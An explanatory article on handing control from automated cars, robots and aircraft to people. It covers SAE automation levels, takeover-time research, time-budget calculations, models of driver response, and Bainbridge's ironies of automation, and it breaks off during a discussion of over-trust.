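# Handing control from autonomous vehicles and robots to people when events move faster than people can react

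## What is a handover, and why is there often too little time for one?

A handover is the transfer of control from a machine that steers itself to a person. Handovers occur in cars, drones, mobile robots and aircraft because none of these machines can handle every situation. When snow covers the lane markings, a sensor fails, or a police officer waves traffic onto the wrong side of the road, many designs pass control to a person. The signal that a person must take control is called a takeover request. Takeover time is the time from that signal (or from a critical event, if no signal comes) to the person's first deliberate control action. The time budget is the time from the signal until the vehicle reaches the hazard or the limit of what the system can do.

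On a motorway, a driver may have only a few seconds to take over and may be halfway through a film when the handover begins. Whether they should have been watching one depends on what kind of automation the car has.

### The driver, the fallback user and the remote helper

The usual reference for automation in cars is *J3016_202104 Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), a standard from SAE International, a professional association of engineers. It defines six levels, from 0 (no automation) to 5 (a car that drives itself everywhere), according to the roles that designers expect the human user, the automation and the rest of the vehicle to play. If the driver of a Level 2 car falls asleep, the car remains Level 2 and the driver is failing to perform the expected role.

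That job is to watch the road the whole time. A Level 2 system steers, accelerates and brakes, but the person in the seat is still driving, even when their feet are off the pedals and they are not steering, according to an SAE chart printed in its magazine, Autonomous Vehicle Engineering (2021). The Alliance for Automotive Innovation, a carmakers' association, expects the Level 2 driver to be ready to take control "with or without warning" (*Levels of Automation*). Ford's BlueCruise and Tesla's Full Self-Driving are both Level 2, despite the name of Tesla's product, and both require eyes on the road, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Ford to offer its first eyes-off driver-assistance system in 2028* (January 2026). In Germany, BMW was offering hands-free driving on selected motorways in November, according to Pforzheimer-Zeitung's *Wo Deutschland beim automatisierten Fahren steht* (2026),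 and the driver there must also stay attentive.

A Level 3 car has an automated driving system (ADS), the hardware and software that perform the whole driving task within stated conditions. Engineers call these conditions (roads, speeds, weather, light) the operational design domain, or ODD. While the ADS drives, the person in the driver's seat is a fallback user, who may do other things but must take over when asked. According to BMW Group's *Autonomous Driving*, they must take the controls "in a matter of seconds". British law treats a vehicle as driving itself only if nobody controls it and nobody needs to monitor it, according to the definition quoted in the Vehicle Certification Agency's *Automated Lane Keeping Systems (ALKS) and Listing of Self-Driving Vehicles*.

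Very few people can buy a Level 3 car in late 2026. Two carmakers used to offer them in Germany, Mercedes-Benz with Drive Pilot in the S-Class and EQS and BMW with Personal Pilot L3 in the 7 Series. In February, heise's *Autonomous Driving* reported that BMW was following Mercedes in dropping the option from its updated model. The companies gave commercial reasons, citing weak demand, expensive hardware and narrow conditions of use. Auto.cz's *Drive Pilot předběhl dobu, připouští Mercedes-Benz* reports that Mercedes's technology chief, Jörg Burzer, has since conceded that Drive Pilot came too early, though the company says it is still working on a successor.

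China has slowly gone the other way. In December 2025, its industry ministry approved a Changan sedan for Level 3 driving at up to 50 km/h on designated expressways in Chongqing, and an Arcfox sedan at up to 80 km/h on three routes in Beijing (speed limits from UA.News, *Volkswagen receives permit in China to test Level 3 system*). A second batch of approvals was still in preparation in October 2026, according to Global Times' *Volkswagen secures L3 testing permit as China-Germany auto innovation co-op grows* (2026). Headlines about newer permits are easy to misread as sales approvals. Volkswagen's permit in Hefei allows road tests but not sales (Lambert, 2026, *Volkswagen gets L3 autonomous driving test permit in China, eyes 2027*), and BYD's permit for 120 km/h is also for testing (TechNode, 2026, *BYD secures permit for Level 3 driving tests at 120 km/h*).

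A Level 4 vehicle needs no driver within its ODD. Waymo's robotaxis are the best-known example, and Zoox's have no steering wheel or pedals, so a passenger could not take over. If a Level 4 vehicle cannot continue, it has to reach a minimal risk condition, usually a stop, without human help. People still support such vehicles from a distance, and in 2021 SAE distinguished two ways of doing so. In remote assistance, as CleanTechnica's *SAE Clarifies Autonomous Driving Levels* (2021) explains, a distant person can tell the vehicle where to go when the software cannot work it out, while the ADS keeps driving. In remote driving, the distant person performs the whole driving task, and SAE does not count this as automated driving.

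The boundary between Levels 3 and 4 is not sharp. According to a summary by the trade magazine ADAS & Autonomous Vehicle International, the same revision allows some automated fallback at Level 3 and some alerts to people on board at Level 4. A car that can stop itself when its fallback user doesn't respond is still Level 3 if its designers expect the user to respond.

### The time inequality

For any of these people to prevent a collision, four things have to fit into the time before the vehicle reaches the hazard:

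detection + signalling + human response + manoeuvre < time to the hazard

In a handover, the machine recognises that something is wrong, its request reaches the person, the person responds, and the vehicle brakes or steers clear. At Level 2, the driver may also have to detect the problem, because the vehicle may not make a request. With a remote helper, signals must travel over the data link in both directions.

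A car travelling at 130 km/h covers 36.1 metres per second. If its sensors first detect a stationary obstacle 250 m away, the car will reach it in 6.9 seconds at constant speed. This example generously assumes that detection and signalling take no time, and that the fallback user starts to brake after 2.7 seconds. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2025) cites a 2019 analysis of 520 takeover cases with roughly that average, although the means of individual studies ranged from under 1 second to almost 20.

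During those 2.7 seconds the car covers 97 m. Its braking distance from speed v at a steady deceleration a is v²/2a. At 4 m/s², which is firm braking but well short of an emergency stop, that is 163 m. The car therefore needs 260 m to stop but has only 250 m, so it hits the obstacle at about 33 km/h.

The inequality should count braking by the distance it uses, converted to time at the car's original speed. Braking to a standstill at this rate lasts 9 seconds, but the car slows down as it brakes and so takes longer to arrive. Stopping takes 163 m, which the car would cover in 4.5 seconds at its original speed. The left-hand side is then 2.7 + 4.5 = 7.2 seconds against a budget of 6.9, and the missing 0.3 seconds correspond to the 10 m shortfall. Subtracting the 4.5 seconds for braking from the budget shows that the person had 2.4 seconds to respond.

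Speed affects this figure more than anything else in the example. The table shows the results of the same calculation for three speeds, with the obstacle still at 250 m and the braking unchanged.

| Speed | Time to the obstacle | Distance covered in 2.7 s | Braking distance | Distance to spare | Longest response that avoids a collision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 km/h | 15.0 s | 45 m | 35 m | 170 m | 12.9 s |
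| 95 km/h | 9.5 s | 71 m | 87 m | 92 m | 6.2 s |
| 130 km/h | 6.9 s | 97 m | 163 m | −10 m | 2.4 s |

The low speed limits of Level 3 systems made them a poor purchase but gave their fallback users time to look up. BMW's Personal Pilot L3 and the first German version of Drive Pilot stopped at 60 km/h, and a later Drive Pilot reached 95. The limit in UN Regulation 157, the international rule for automated lane keeping, rose to 130 km/h with an amendment that GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2022) lists as adopted, and Mercedes wants its next Level 3 system to reach that speed. Going from 60 to 130 km/h removes more than four fifths of the time the person has to respond, because the obstacle arrives sooner and the braking distance grows with the square of the speed.

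The 10 m figure depends heavily on the assumed braking, though. On a dry road a modern car can brake at about 8 m/s². A driver who brakes that hard after 2.7 seconds stops with about 70 m to spare, and even one who takes 4.6 seconds just avoids the obstacle. On the other hand, the example is optimistic in assuming that the car detects the obstacle instantly, that the driver brakes fully from the first touch of the pedal, and that braking is the right response. It also assumes that the car holds its speed while it waits, whereas in the takeover sequence that Liang and colleagues describe, the system starts to slow down when it issues the request. If the car in the example braked by itself at 4 m/s² from the moment of detection, it would stop 87 m short of the obstacle, whatever the driver did. Holding its speed for 2.7 seconds while it waits for the driver uses up more than that 87 m.

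### Limits known in advance and sudden hazards

A motorway exit is on the map, so the car can request a handover well in advance. At 130 km/h, an exit 2 km ahead is 55 seconds away, and if that is too little time, the car can issue the request at 4 km instead. Designers can therefore choose the time budget for an exit, whereas the road and the sensors set it for an obstacle at the edge of sensor range.

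A system can know about many limits of its ODD beforehand. According to BMWBLOG, a site that follows the company, BMW's Level 3 system did not work in roadworks, at toll plazas, in rain, or in wintry conditions below 3 °C. Toll plazas are in fixed places, and a thermometer gives plenty of notice of falling temperatures. Roadworks and rain are harder to anticipate. A map can include roadworks that somebody has reported, but not cones that a crew put out ten minutes ago, and a cloudburst can go from first drops to blinding spray faster than a forecast updates. A handover can still work for rain if the system treats the first drops as the limit instead of waiting for the spray.

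A sudden hazard offers no such choice. Suppose a tyre comes off a lorry and lands in the lane 60 m ahead. Even if the car immediately asks the fallback user to take over, at 130 km/h it reaches the tyre in 1.7 seconds, a full second before the average person in the example has touched the brake. Longer-range sensors would not help, because there was nothing to see earlier.

Some objects that appear at the edge of sensor range are less urgent, because the time available depends on the closing speed. A car doing 130 km/h takes 18 seconds to reach a lorry 250 m ahead doing 80 km/h in the same lane, and many people could respond in that time. There is often too little time when the object is stationary or oncoming, or enters the lane at short range.

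UN Regulation 157 seems to reflect this reasoning. Its introduction, in the copy hosted by MarkLines, requires the active system to "manage all situations including failures" and to be capable of stopping if the driver does not respond properly to a request to take over. A Level 3 system under that rule may ask for a handover, but it may not rely on one to avoid a tyre in the road. A Level 2 driver has no such protection and must handle every sudden hazard the system misses, so Level 2 depends on the driver already looking at the hazard.

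Liang and colleagues call the time budget minus the takeover time the "takeover buffer". Designers can make it as large as they like for the motorway exit, but for the tyre it is minus one second. The researchers want the buffer to be positive but small, because drivers may take a very early request for a false alarm and ignore it.

### Reacting is quicker than understanding

A takeover time of 2.7 seconds is much longer than a typical reaction-test result because a fallback user has more to work out. Pressing a button when a lamp lights up takes a fraction of a second, and even in half a second a car at 130 km/h would travel only 18 m. The person taking the test knows beforehand what the signal will be and how to respond. A fallback user who looks up from a film knows neither, and has to find the other vehicles, judge which are closing in, work out what prompted the request, and decide between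 braking and changing lanes.

Liang and colleagues describe a handover in which the driver puts aside any other activity, then perceives the scene, understands it and predicts how it will develop. There is usually a lag while that activity and driving compete for attention. If time runs out before the driver has finished these steps, the driver acts anyway, which they call "rush control".

The distinction also affects what a published takeover time means. The international standard ISO 21959 defines it as the time from the request to the start of manual driving, but researchers interpret "start" in two ways. Some measure until the driver is physically ready, with hands and feet at the controls. Liang and colleagues point to two studies in which this interval hardly changed between traffic situations, probably because taking hold of the wheel is largely a reflex. The interval is therefore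 a poor measure of how hard the situation was to understand. Others, including Liang and colleagues, measure until the driver's first conscious input, usually identified by a steering angle above 2 degrees or a brake pedal pressed more than 10% of the way down.

The second measure is better for setting a time budget, but it is still a proxy. A startled driver can push the pedal past 10%, which ends the measurement, without having checked whether a lorry is close behind. Liang and colleagues therefore treat takeover time as the lower limit of a sufficient time budget.

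## How long do people need to take control safely?

In most experiments, drivers make their first deliberate input two or three seconds after a takeover request. They need roughly eight to ten seconds to steer and hold their speed steadily again. Many hazards arrive between those two moments, so the time needed depends on how fully the driver must recover before the car reaches the hazard, and on how slow a driver the designers want to allow for.

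### From the signal to steady driving

A takeover starts when the driver notices the signal. Somebody looking at a phone can miss a light on the dashboard, but will usually hear a chime or feel the seat vibrate. The driver then looks at the road and reaches for the wheel. In a study Gold and Bengler published in 2014, drivers given 5 seconds to take over first looked at the road ahead after 0.7 seconds and touched the wheel after 1.5 seconds. Drivers given 7 seconds took 0.9 and 1.8 seconds.

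People spend much of the take-over time moving their arms to the controls. Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019), in *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*, describe an experiment in which drivers took longer to move their arms from another task to the controls than to perceive and process the request, especially when their arms had far to go.

Drivers start to understand the situation while they make these movements and continue afterwards. Those with time to spare check their mirrors and adjust their seating position before they take over, but those without it act before they have understood the situation. In the simulator experiment reported in *“Take over!” How long does it take to get the driver back into the loop?* (Gold, Damböck and colleagues, 2013), drivers made their first deliberate input after an average of 2.10 seconds when they had 5 seconds to take over, and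 2.89 seconds when they had 7.

Most studies stop measuring there, but the driver is not yet driving normally. In *Post-Takeover Proficiency in Conditionally Automated Driving*, Gruden, Tomažič and Jakus (2024) compared successive time windows in two simulator experiments and found that steering and speed settled after eight to ten seconds. Steering variability still differed between the windows that began at 6 and 8 seconds, but did not change significantly after that. Skin conductance, a sign of arousal, was still changing between the last two windows, which began at 10 and 12 seconds.

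In the literature that Gruden and colleagues reviewed, the average time from the request to the system's limit was 6 seconds. A typical participant therefore reached the hazard before settling down. This need not cause a crash, because a driver can avoid an obstacle with untidy steering, and some of the untidiness may come from the manoeuvre itself. But a driver who met a second hazard in those ten seconds would still be recovering from the first.

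### What 129 studies found

The 2.7 seconds in the earlier braking example is a rounded mean (2.72 seconds) from Zhang and colleagues, who searched the literature up to December 2018 and found 129 usable studies with 4,556 participants. They calculated it from 520 values, each an average (or, in ten studies, an adjusted median) for a group of drivers in one condition. These values range from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, and the times of individual drivers range more widely. The longest average comes from a study in which drivers saw a 60-second countdown and used about 20 seconds of it. Toward the short end, participants in a different study took 0.87 seconds to brake for a conspicuous red stop sign.

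Zhang and colleagues analysed the collection in three ways to find out what affects takeover time. First, they compared pairs of conditions within the same study, such as holding a device and not holding one, and averaged the differences in seconds. These comparisons support claims about causes because the experimenters varied one condition and kept the rest constant, but each comparison rests on only 4 to 17 studies. Second, they correlated 18 features of the experiments with takeover times across all the studies. This uses far more data, but it is hard to separate the effects of features that tend to occur together. Older participants, for example, appear more often in expensive simulators. Third, they fitted a linear mixed-effects model, a regression that estimates several effects at once and gives each study its own baseline.

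The model predicts the logarithm of takeover time:

ln T = a + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + … + study effect + residual

Each x is 1 if a condition applies and 0 if it doesn't. Because the scale is logarithmic, the effects multiply. A handheld device has a coefficient of 0.231, which multiplies takeover time by e^0.231 = 1.26. The presence of other road users who affect the driver's choice multiplies it by 1.20. The model's reference driver, who hears an audible request during a hands-free visual task in an urgent situation without other traffic, takes 2.15 seconds. If that driver is holding a phone and there is such traffic around the car, the predicted time is 2.15 × 1.26 × 1.20 = 3.25 seconds.

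The table sets the differences within studies beside the model's estimates for the reference driver.

| Change in conditions | Average difference within studies | Estimate from the model |
|---|---|---|
| Longer time budget or less urgency | +1.35 s | +1.28 s |
| Handheld device | +1.33 s | +0.56 s |
| Visual task with hands free | +0.29 s | +0.20 s |
| Other road users nearby | +0.49 s | +0.43 s |
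| Request with sound rather than without | −1.41 s | −0.51 s |
| Second takeover rather than the first | −1.00 s | not estimated |

The two columns show every shared effect in the same direction, but they differ on the size of the effects of handheld devices and sound. The within-study figure for sound comes from five or fewer studies that compared it with a purely visual signal, so the smaller estimate is probably the better guide. Vibration shortened takeover time by the same 1.41 seconds compared with a visual signal, again in a handful of studies. Zhang and colleagues think new types of signal would do little to shorten the average takeover time if requests already use more than a visual signal. They would prefer that drivers not hold devices where takeovers may be urgent, and suggest a mounted display instead.

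The average takeover time seems optimistic because it includes many drivers who had just practiced. Drivers responded a second faster the second time they had to take over, and in 92 of the 129 studies the same people drove in several conditions. An owner who has to take over only twice a year would not have had that recent practice.

Age had no consistent effect, even though some of the comparisons were between people in their twenties and people around seventy. Older people have slower simple reactions, but Zhang and colleagues suggest that they may compensate by taking over promptly even when they don't have to, or by becoming less absorbed in other activities.

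The most useful result for setting a time budget may be a correlation of 0.82 between the mean takeover time and its standard deviation, across the 397 conditions with data on both. Conditions that slow the average driver usually also make takeover times vary more. If phone users take a second longer on average, a design that allows them one extra second will not give the slowest of them enough time.

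### Drivers use the time they have

Urgency has such a large effect because takeover time depends on how soon drivers choose to act as well as how soon they can. Zhang and colleagues take this distinction from research on braking in ordinary cars, where drivers who see no need to hurry don't brake as soon as they can. A long takeover time can therefore mean that a careful driver had time to spare.

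In the experiment by Gold and colleagues, drivers who had 2 more seconds to take control responded about 0.8 seconds later, which left them about 1.2 more seconds for the manoeuvre. The researchers reported that drivers with less time decided and reacted faster but generally worse.

The 7-second budget used by Gold and colleagues became a common choice in later experiments. In their 2025 review of 100 articles, however, Liang and colleagues note that Gold's drivers still understood the situation poorly at 7 seconds. The other experiments in the review gave conflicting results on how takeover time changes with the budget. Shahini and colleagues (2023) found a steady rise, with means of 2.05, 2.45 and 2.60 seconds for budgets of 5, 8 and 10 seconds. Wu and colleagues (2024) measured means of 2.07, 2.98, 3.47 and 3.08 seconds for budgets of 3, 7, 11 and 15 seconds. Huang and Pitts (2022) found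 that going from 4 to 7 seconds changed the mean by only 0.04 seconds, and Clark and Feng (2017) found slightly quicker takeovers with the longer budget. Beyond about 7 seconds, most of the extra time seems to go into the takeover buffer.

When there is no hazard, some people take much longer. In Eriksson and Stanton's (2017) study of unhurried takeovers, times ranged from 1.9 to 25.7 seconds with a heavy tail of slow drivers, according to Wang and Zhou (2026) in *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*. Eriksson, Petermeijer and colleagues report in *Rolling out the red (and green) carpet* that the median driver takes 2.1 to 3.5 seconds longer without time pressure than with it, depending on what else they are doing. These figures apply to a motorway exit, where the car can request a takeover a minute ahead. Giving drivers only 7 seconds before an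 exit because drivers in emergencies respond within 3 would rush them for no reason.

Recommendations in the literature range from 5 to 15 seconds, partly because researchers define success differently. Wan and Wu (2018) wanted takeovers to be both safe and efficient and accepted 10 seconds, whereas the older drivers Yin and Pan (2020) asked about their own experience preferred 45 seconds to 15. The suitable time also depends on speed. Tanshi and Söffker (2022) judged 7 seconds too long at 80 km/h but suitable between 100 and 130 km/h.

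Liang and colleagues subtracted takeover times from the recommended budgets and obtained an average buffer of 6.0 seconds, against an average takeover time of 2.65 seconds. Researchers therefore recommend leaving more than twice as long after the first input as before it. This ratio summarises their recommendations and is not independent evidence that they are right. In the version of the review published in 2026, Liang and colleagues describe the relationship between budget and outcomes as an inverted U, in which outcomes improve once the budget exceeds the takeover time and get worse when it becomes unnecessarily long. They don't give a figure for the budget at which outcomes start to get worse.

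### Budgets that adapt to the driver

If takeover times vary this much, a car could in principle give each driver a different time budget. In *Adaptive Time Budgets for Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transition*, Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2025) propose predicting how long each driver will take and adding a buffer. To find the right buffer, they tested 57 people in a simulator, driving at 100 km/h. Each participant took over nine times, across three levels of traffic and three levels of a memory task, and the request to take over came 7 seconds before a collision site.

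In a study by Liang and colleagues, every driver avoided the collision. Heavier traffic worsened all six measures, including the smallest time to collision (distance divided by closing speed) and the drivers' own sense of risk. The memory task had no significant effect on how hard drivers braked or steered. Drivers with a buffer of 5 to 6 seconds did best, and the researchers suggest that range as a target.

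Every driver had 7 seconds to take over, so a buffer of 5 to 6 seconds means that the driver took over within 1 to 2 seconds. These drivers may have been more capable, or may have had an empty road in front of them. The experiment shows that quick takeovers went well in this setting, but not that a slow driver would do equally well if the car asked earlier.

The drivers' stated wishes are better evidence for longer budgets. After each takeover, participants moved a slider to show how much more or less time they would have liked, and most wanted more. Their preferred budget was close to 6.14 seconds plus 0.86 times their takeover time. Liang and colleagues used these answers to derive a rule that adds 6.35 seconds to a predicted takeover time of up to 3 seconds, and 5.30 seconds to a longer one. The rule predicted the stated preferences with a mean error 13% lower than a fixed 7-second budget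 did, but nobody has yet driven with it. Oddly, it also gives a driver with a predicted takeover time of 3.1 seconds less time than one with 3.0 seconds (8.4 seconds instead of 9.35).

Even a smoother rule would help only when the timing of the car's request is flexible. Liang and colleagues exclude time-critical events such as a sudden cut-in, for which the system must issue its request or take evasive action immediately.

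### Why the slowest drivers set the budget

A budget equal to the average takeover time would fail a large share of drivers, and published averages with standard deviations make it possible to estimate how many would miss a longer one. Takeover times are skewed to the right: nobody can respond in less than zero seconds, but some people take two or three times the average. A lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the time follows a normal (bell-shaped) curve, has this form. If m is the mean and s the standard deviation of the takeover times, the variance and mean of their logarithms are

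σ² = ln(1 + s²/m²)

μ = ln m − σ²/2

and the share of drivers who exceed a budget B is 1 − Φ((ln B − μ)/σ), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution.

Li, Blythe, Guo and Namdeo (2018) timed older drivers who were reading when an audible and visible request to take control came. Liang and colleagues give the mean time as 4.33 seconds and the standard deviation as 1.84 seconds. If the times are lognormally distributed, σ² = ln(1 + 0.1806) = 0.166, so σ = 0.407, and μ = 1.466 − 0.083 = 1.383. For a budget of 7 seconds, (ln 7 − μ)/σ = (1.946 − 1.383)/0.407 = 1.38, so about 8% of these drivers would take longer than 7 seconds.

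A driver who takes over within the time budget but with only a tenth of a second left will still hit the obstacle. The last column of the table therefore counts every driver with less than 4 seconds left after taking over. In one study that Liang and colleagues describe, 4 seconds was the shortest remaining time that kept collisions down to the rate the researchers had chosen.

| Time budget | Drivers who have not taken over in time | Drivers with less than 4 s left |
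|---|---|---|
| 5 s | 29% | nearly all |
| 7 s | 8% | 76% |
| 10 s | 1.2% | 16% |

Mercedes-Benz gave its drivers 10 seconds, according to Liang and colleagues' work on adaptive budgets. By these figures, nearly everyone could take over in that time, but about one in six older readers would have little time left to do anything difficult. The estimates also depend on the shape of the distribution. A normal distribution with the same mean and standard deviation would put only 0.1% of drivers beyond 10 seconds, a twelfth of the lognormal figure.

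These percentages probably overstate the failures at 5 and 7 seconds, because Li's drivers were in a situation of low urgency and people hurry when they can see that they must. In a more urgent experiment, Körber and colleagues (2016) gave drivers 7 seconds. Their slowest group, young drivers holding a phone conversation in medium traffic, averaged 3.70 seconds with a standard deviation of 0.97, and the same formula puts only 0.5% beyond 7 seconds. But urgent experiments can understate failures, because researchers cannot record a takeover time for somebody who never responds. Zhang and colleagues warn that some participants have failed to react and that leaving them out makes the reported mean too low.

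The slowest takeover times are even harder to estimate, since many of the studies had only about 20 participants. If one driver in a hundred took dangerously long, an experiment with 20 drivers would include no such driver 82% of the time. Extrapolating from a curve fitted to the other drivers means assuming that the slowest do the same thing as everyone else, only more slowly, which isn't true of someone who has fallen asleep. Zhang and colleagues therefore decline to derive a safe time budget from their data, and point out that accidents may come from takeover times beyond the 99.999th percentile.

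### Quick takeovers that go badly

The findings from Gold's experiment suggest that a short takeover time isn't necessarily a good result. Short times also cluster in situations that are already the most dangerous, so a low average can be a sign of trouble. Several of the studies that Zhang and colleagues reviewed found that drivers with little time or a heavy mental load responded quickly but braked or steered sharply.

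Researchers measure the quality of a takeover by what the car does afterwards, such as its hardest deceleration, its largest steering angle or its shortest time to collision. None of these is reliable alone. A driver can keep a comfortable time to collision by braking violently, as Liang and colleagues point out in their review, but that might endanger the car behind. Collisions are the outcome that matters, but they are too rare in small experiments to compare designs.

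The experiment on adaptive budgets seems to point the other way, because its quick drivers did well. The two results can both hold if drivers are quick for different reasons. Some understand the scene early and still have time to act gently, while others are running out of time and act before they have fully assessed it. Reaction time alone doesn't distinguish them. In the same experiment, drivers who completed the evasive action within one second of regaining control tended to perform poorly, which Liang and colleagues attribute to rushing or overreacting.

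*Adaptive Bounded-Rationality Modeling of Early-Stage Takeover in Shared-Control Driving* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) concludes from earlier research that reaction time and eyes on the road only weakly predict how well drivers control the car after a handover. Their control is especially hard to predict in the first three seconds. In one study the paper cites, an attempt to classify control in that period as good or bad from physiological and contextual data reached an F1 score of only 64% (the score combines missed cases and false alarms, and 100% is perfect).

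### How evidence builds up to a response

Response times vary even when the same person meets the same hazard twice. Evidence-accumulation models explain this by supposing that people collect noisy evidence that they need to act, and act when the total reaches a threshold. In the simplest common version, the drift-diffusion model, the evidence x changes over a short time dt by

dx = v dt + c dW

where v is the average rate at which evidence arrives, and c dW is random noise of strength c. If the threshold is A, and t₀ is the time for everything else, such as moving a foot, the mean response time is t₀ + A/v and the variance is Ac²/v³.

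Halving v doubles the decision part of the mean, A/v, but multiplies the variance by eight. Weak evidence therefore makes people slower and much less predictable, which would produce the link between mean and spread that Zhang and colleagues found. The model also produces a long right tail, because noise can delay a decision by much more than it can bring it forward.

On the road, much of the evidence is visual. As a car approaches an obstacle, its image grows slowly at first and then very fast, an effect called looming. Wang and Zhou measure looming as closing speed divided by distance. For a stationary obstacle at 130 km/h, it is 0.14 per second at 250 m and 0.72 per second at 50 m. They cite studies of real driving in which looming and accumulated evidence explain the start of braking better than a fixed reaction time does.

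If evidence accumulates in proportion to looming, without noise, while the car approaches at constant speed, a tighter budget should produce a faster response. With a budget B, the evidence after t seconds is proportional to ln(B/(B − t)), so the driver always reaches the threshold after the same fraction of the budget. Gold's drivers fit this prediction, taking on average 2.10 of 5 seconds (42%) and 2.89 of 7 (41%). But two averages are a weak test, and Wu's results don't fit, because those drivers used 69% of a 3-second budget and 21% of a 15-second one.

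The likely reason is that a takeover request is also evidence that the driver needs to act. A driver with 15 seconds does not wait for the obstacle to loom, because the car has already told them to act. With 3 seconds, moving hands and feet takes up most of the available time, however strong the evidence is. A realistic model also has to delay the visual evidence until the driver looks up, which is one way to account for the extra time needed by someone reading or watching a film.

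According to Wang and Zhou, McDonald and colleagues (2019) reviewed computational models of takeovers and considered evidence accumulation the most promising type. They also concluded that drivers respond to a takeover much as they respond to an emergency while driving manually. These models mostly predict when a person will act, not how well. Sun and colleagues tried to predict how well with a different kind of model, which simulates a driver who misjudges distances, shies away from looming objects and acts after a delay. The model adjusts these weaknesses in real time based on the real driver's actions. In a vehicle-in-the-loop test with 41 people, it anticipated more of the hazardous takeovers, and anticipated them earlier, than versions that did not adjust.

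### What simulators cannot show

Only 5 of the 129 studies in Zhang's meta-analysis used a real car. Simulators let researchers stage a crash site seven seconds ahead, which would be too dangerous on a real motorway, and repeat it exactly. But participants know that nothing can hurt them, so they may not hurry as they would on a road. They also know that the experiment is about taking over, which probably makes them quicker. In Liang's work on adaptive budgets, people practised for ten minutes and then received each request to take over 30 to 60 seconds after the automation had started. A car's owner might get one after an uneventful hour on the motorway, when they are tired and no longer expecting it.

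Nobody knows how these biases add up. Zhang and colleagues trust simulators more for the direction of an effect than for its size in seconds, which seems right. Holding a phone very likely makes people slower to take control on real roads too, but it is much less certain that the delay is 1.33 seconds.

Takeovers in real cars appear faster. Liang and colleagues cite 1,143 takeovers reported by four manufacturers, with an overall average of 1.14 seconds. But the drivers were probably trained test drivers who were watching the road, so the average is a poor guide to how quickly a fallback user watching a film could take over.

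Wang and Zhou assembled a much larger record of ordinary driving, with 16,446 takeovers by 364 drivers of Level 2 cars. Some of the cars ran openpilot, a driver-assistance system that owners can add to a car, and the rest used the manufacturer's own assistance while openpilot equipment recorded the drive. Many of the drives came from volunteers in the openpilot community, who may not resemble other drivers. Their main analysis covers 6,206 takeovers in which the driver was staying in lane or following another car, and excludes planned turns, lane changes and stops at lights.

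Many of these takeovers happened without a request, so they have no takeover time in the usual sense. In 65.6% of the cases with braking or steering, the driver started to act before the assistance switched off, typically by less than a tenth of a second. This is partly by design, since pressing the brake commonly switches the assistance off.

In 2,031 cases, the car was still closing on the vehicle ahead when the assistance switched off. In 78.5% of them, the smallest time to collision was lower in the five seconds after the switch than in the five seconds before. Among the takeovers that involved braking, the average time to collision kept falling for about 1.2 seconds after the switch.

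Some of this is geometry, because time to collision can keep falling even when the driver is braking hard enough to avoid a crash. It starts to rise only when the car's deceleration relative to the vehicle ahead exceeds the closing speed squared divided by the gap. With a gap of 40 m and a closing speed of 10 m/s, that threshold is 2.5 m/s². A steady relative deceleration of 1.25 m/s² would be just enough to avoid contact, but time to collision would fall throughout.

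Wang and Zhou also estimated how long the conflicts lasted. They counted a conflict as over once the car had, for at least a second, either stopped closing in or returned to its earlier time to collision. The median conflict ended 2.1 seconds after the assistance switched off. About a quarter were still unresolved after five seconds, although these drivers were supposed to have been watching the road from the start.

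## Why do people who supervise a machine miss the moment to act?

People who supervise a machine that rarely fails get little practice at taking over and have little reason to expect they will need to. Some stop watching, while others see the hazard but assume the machine will deal with it. Plant operators and pilots had these problems decades before drivers did.

### Bainbridge's ironies

*Ironies of Automation* (1983), by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, describes how designers who consider operators unreliable automate as much of their work as possible. Operators keep the tasks that designers cannot automate, including the rare, difficult cases, but they no longer do the routine work that used to give them practice for those cases. Most of Bainbridge's examples came from process plants, and some from aircraft.

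An experienced operator can move a process to a new level smoothly with few adjustments, while a beginner overshoots and corrects, so the output swings around the target. Physical skills fade without use, so a once-skilled operator may control the process like a beginner after a long spell of watching. If the readings then look odd, the operator will struggle to tell whether the plant is faulty or the last adjustment was a mistake. Something has usually gone wrong by the time the operator takes over, so the work calls for more skill than usual.

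Knowledge fades in a similar way. People recall best what they use often, and they learn how a process behaves by acting on it and seeing the result. Bainbridge reported a concern that the automated plants of her day relied on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations would not have.

Operators also need to know what the plant is doing when they take over, so manual operators sometimes came into the control room 15 to 30 minutes early to get a feel for it. A road is simpler than a chemical plant, but a fallback user may have only ten seconds to work out what is happening.

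Bainbridge suggested that operators control the process by hand for a short part of each shift, or practise on a simulator. Because nobody can simulate an unknown fault, she wanted training for extreme situations to teach general strategies rather than specific responses. The most successful automated systems may need the most spending on training, because their operators rarely have to step in. She called for a reliable automatic response to failures that unfold within seconds. If that was impossible and the consequences of failure were unacceptable, she thought nobody should build the plant.

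Her point about fading skills applies more to pilots and plant operators than to most of today's drivers, who still steer for themselves on many journeys. But ordinary driving gives them no practice at noticing and correcting the automation's mistakes in time.

### Attention, awareness and trust

Bainbridge cited vigilance experiments in which even highly motivated people could not keep effective visual attention on a source of information for more than about half an hour if very little happened there. An alarm can monitor it instead, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm fails. Making operators keep a log doesn't solve the problem, because people can write down numbers without taking them in.

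The half-hour figure does not transfer directly to driving, because a motorway offers plenty to look at and only the automation's failures are rare. A driver can therefore keep watching the traffic but gradually stop checking how the car responds to it.

The researcher Mica Endsley introduced the concept of situation awareness, which *When Context Dominates* (Azimi, Hakiminejad and colleagues, 2026) summarises as perceiving the elements of a scene, comprehending them and projecting what will happen next. A driver might see brake lights, realise that the traffic has stopped, and predict that the car will not stop in time. A driver reading a phone may miss the brake lights altogether, but even one who is watching the road and sees them may get the prediction wrong, because it depends on what the automation is about to do.

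*Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving*, a simulator study, compared people driving manually with people supervising a Level 2 system. Those supervising made their first relevant manoeuvre significantly later and had less time to collision. The study reported only one isolated difference in when drivers first looked at a hazard, which the researchers suspected was due to chance. Supervision seems to have delayed the response more than the first look.

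Over-trust, which means relying on a machine more than its abilities justify, can explain such a delay. It can also grow out of accurate observation. Suppose a driver has watched a car brake correctly for slower traffic 200 times. Laplace's rule of succession estimates the chance of failure next time as

(failures + 1)/(trials + 2) = 1/202, or about 0.5%.

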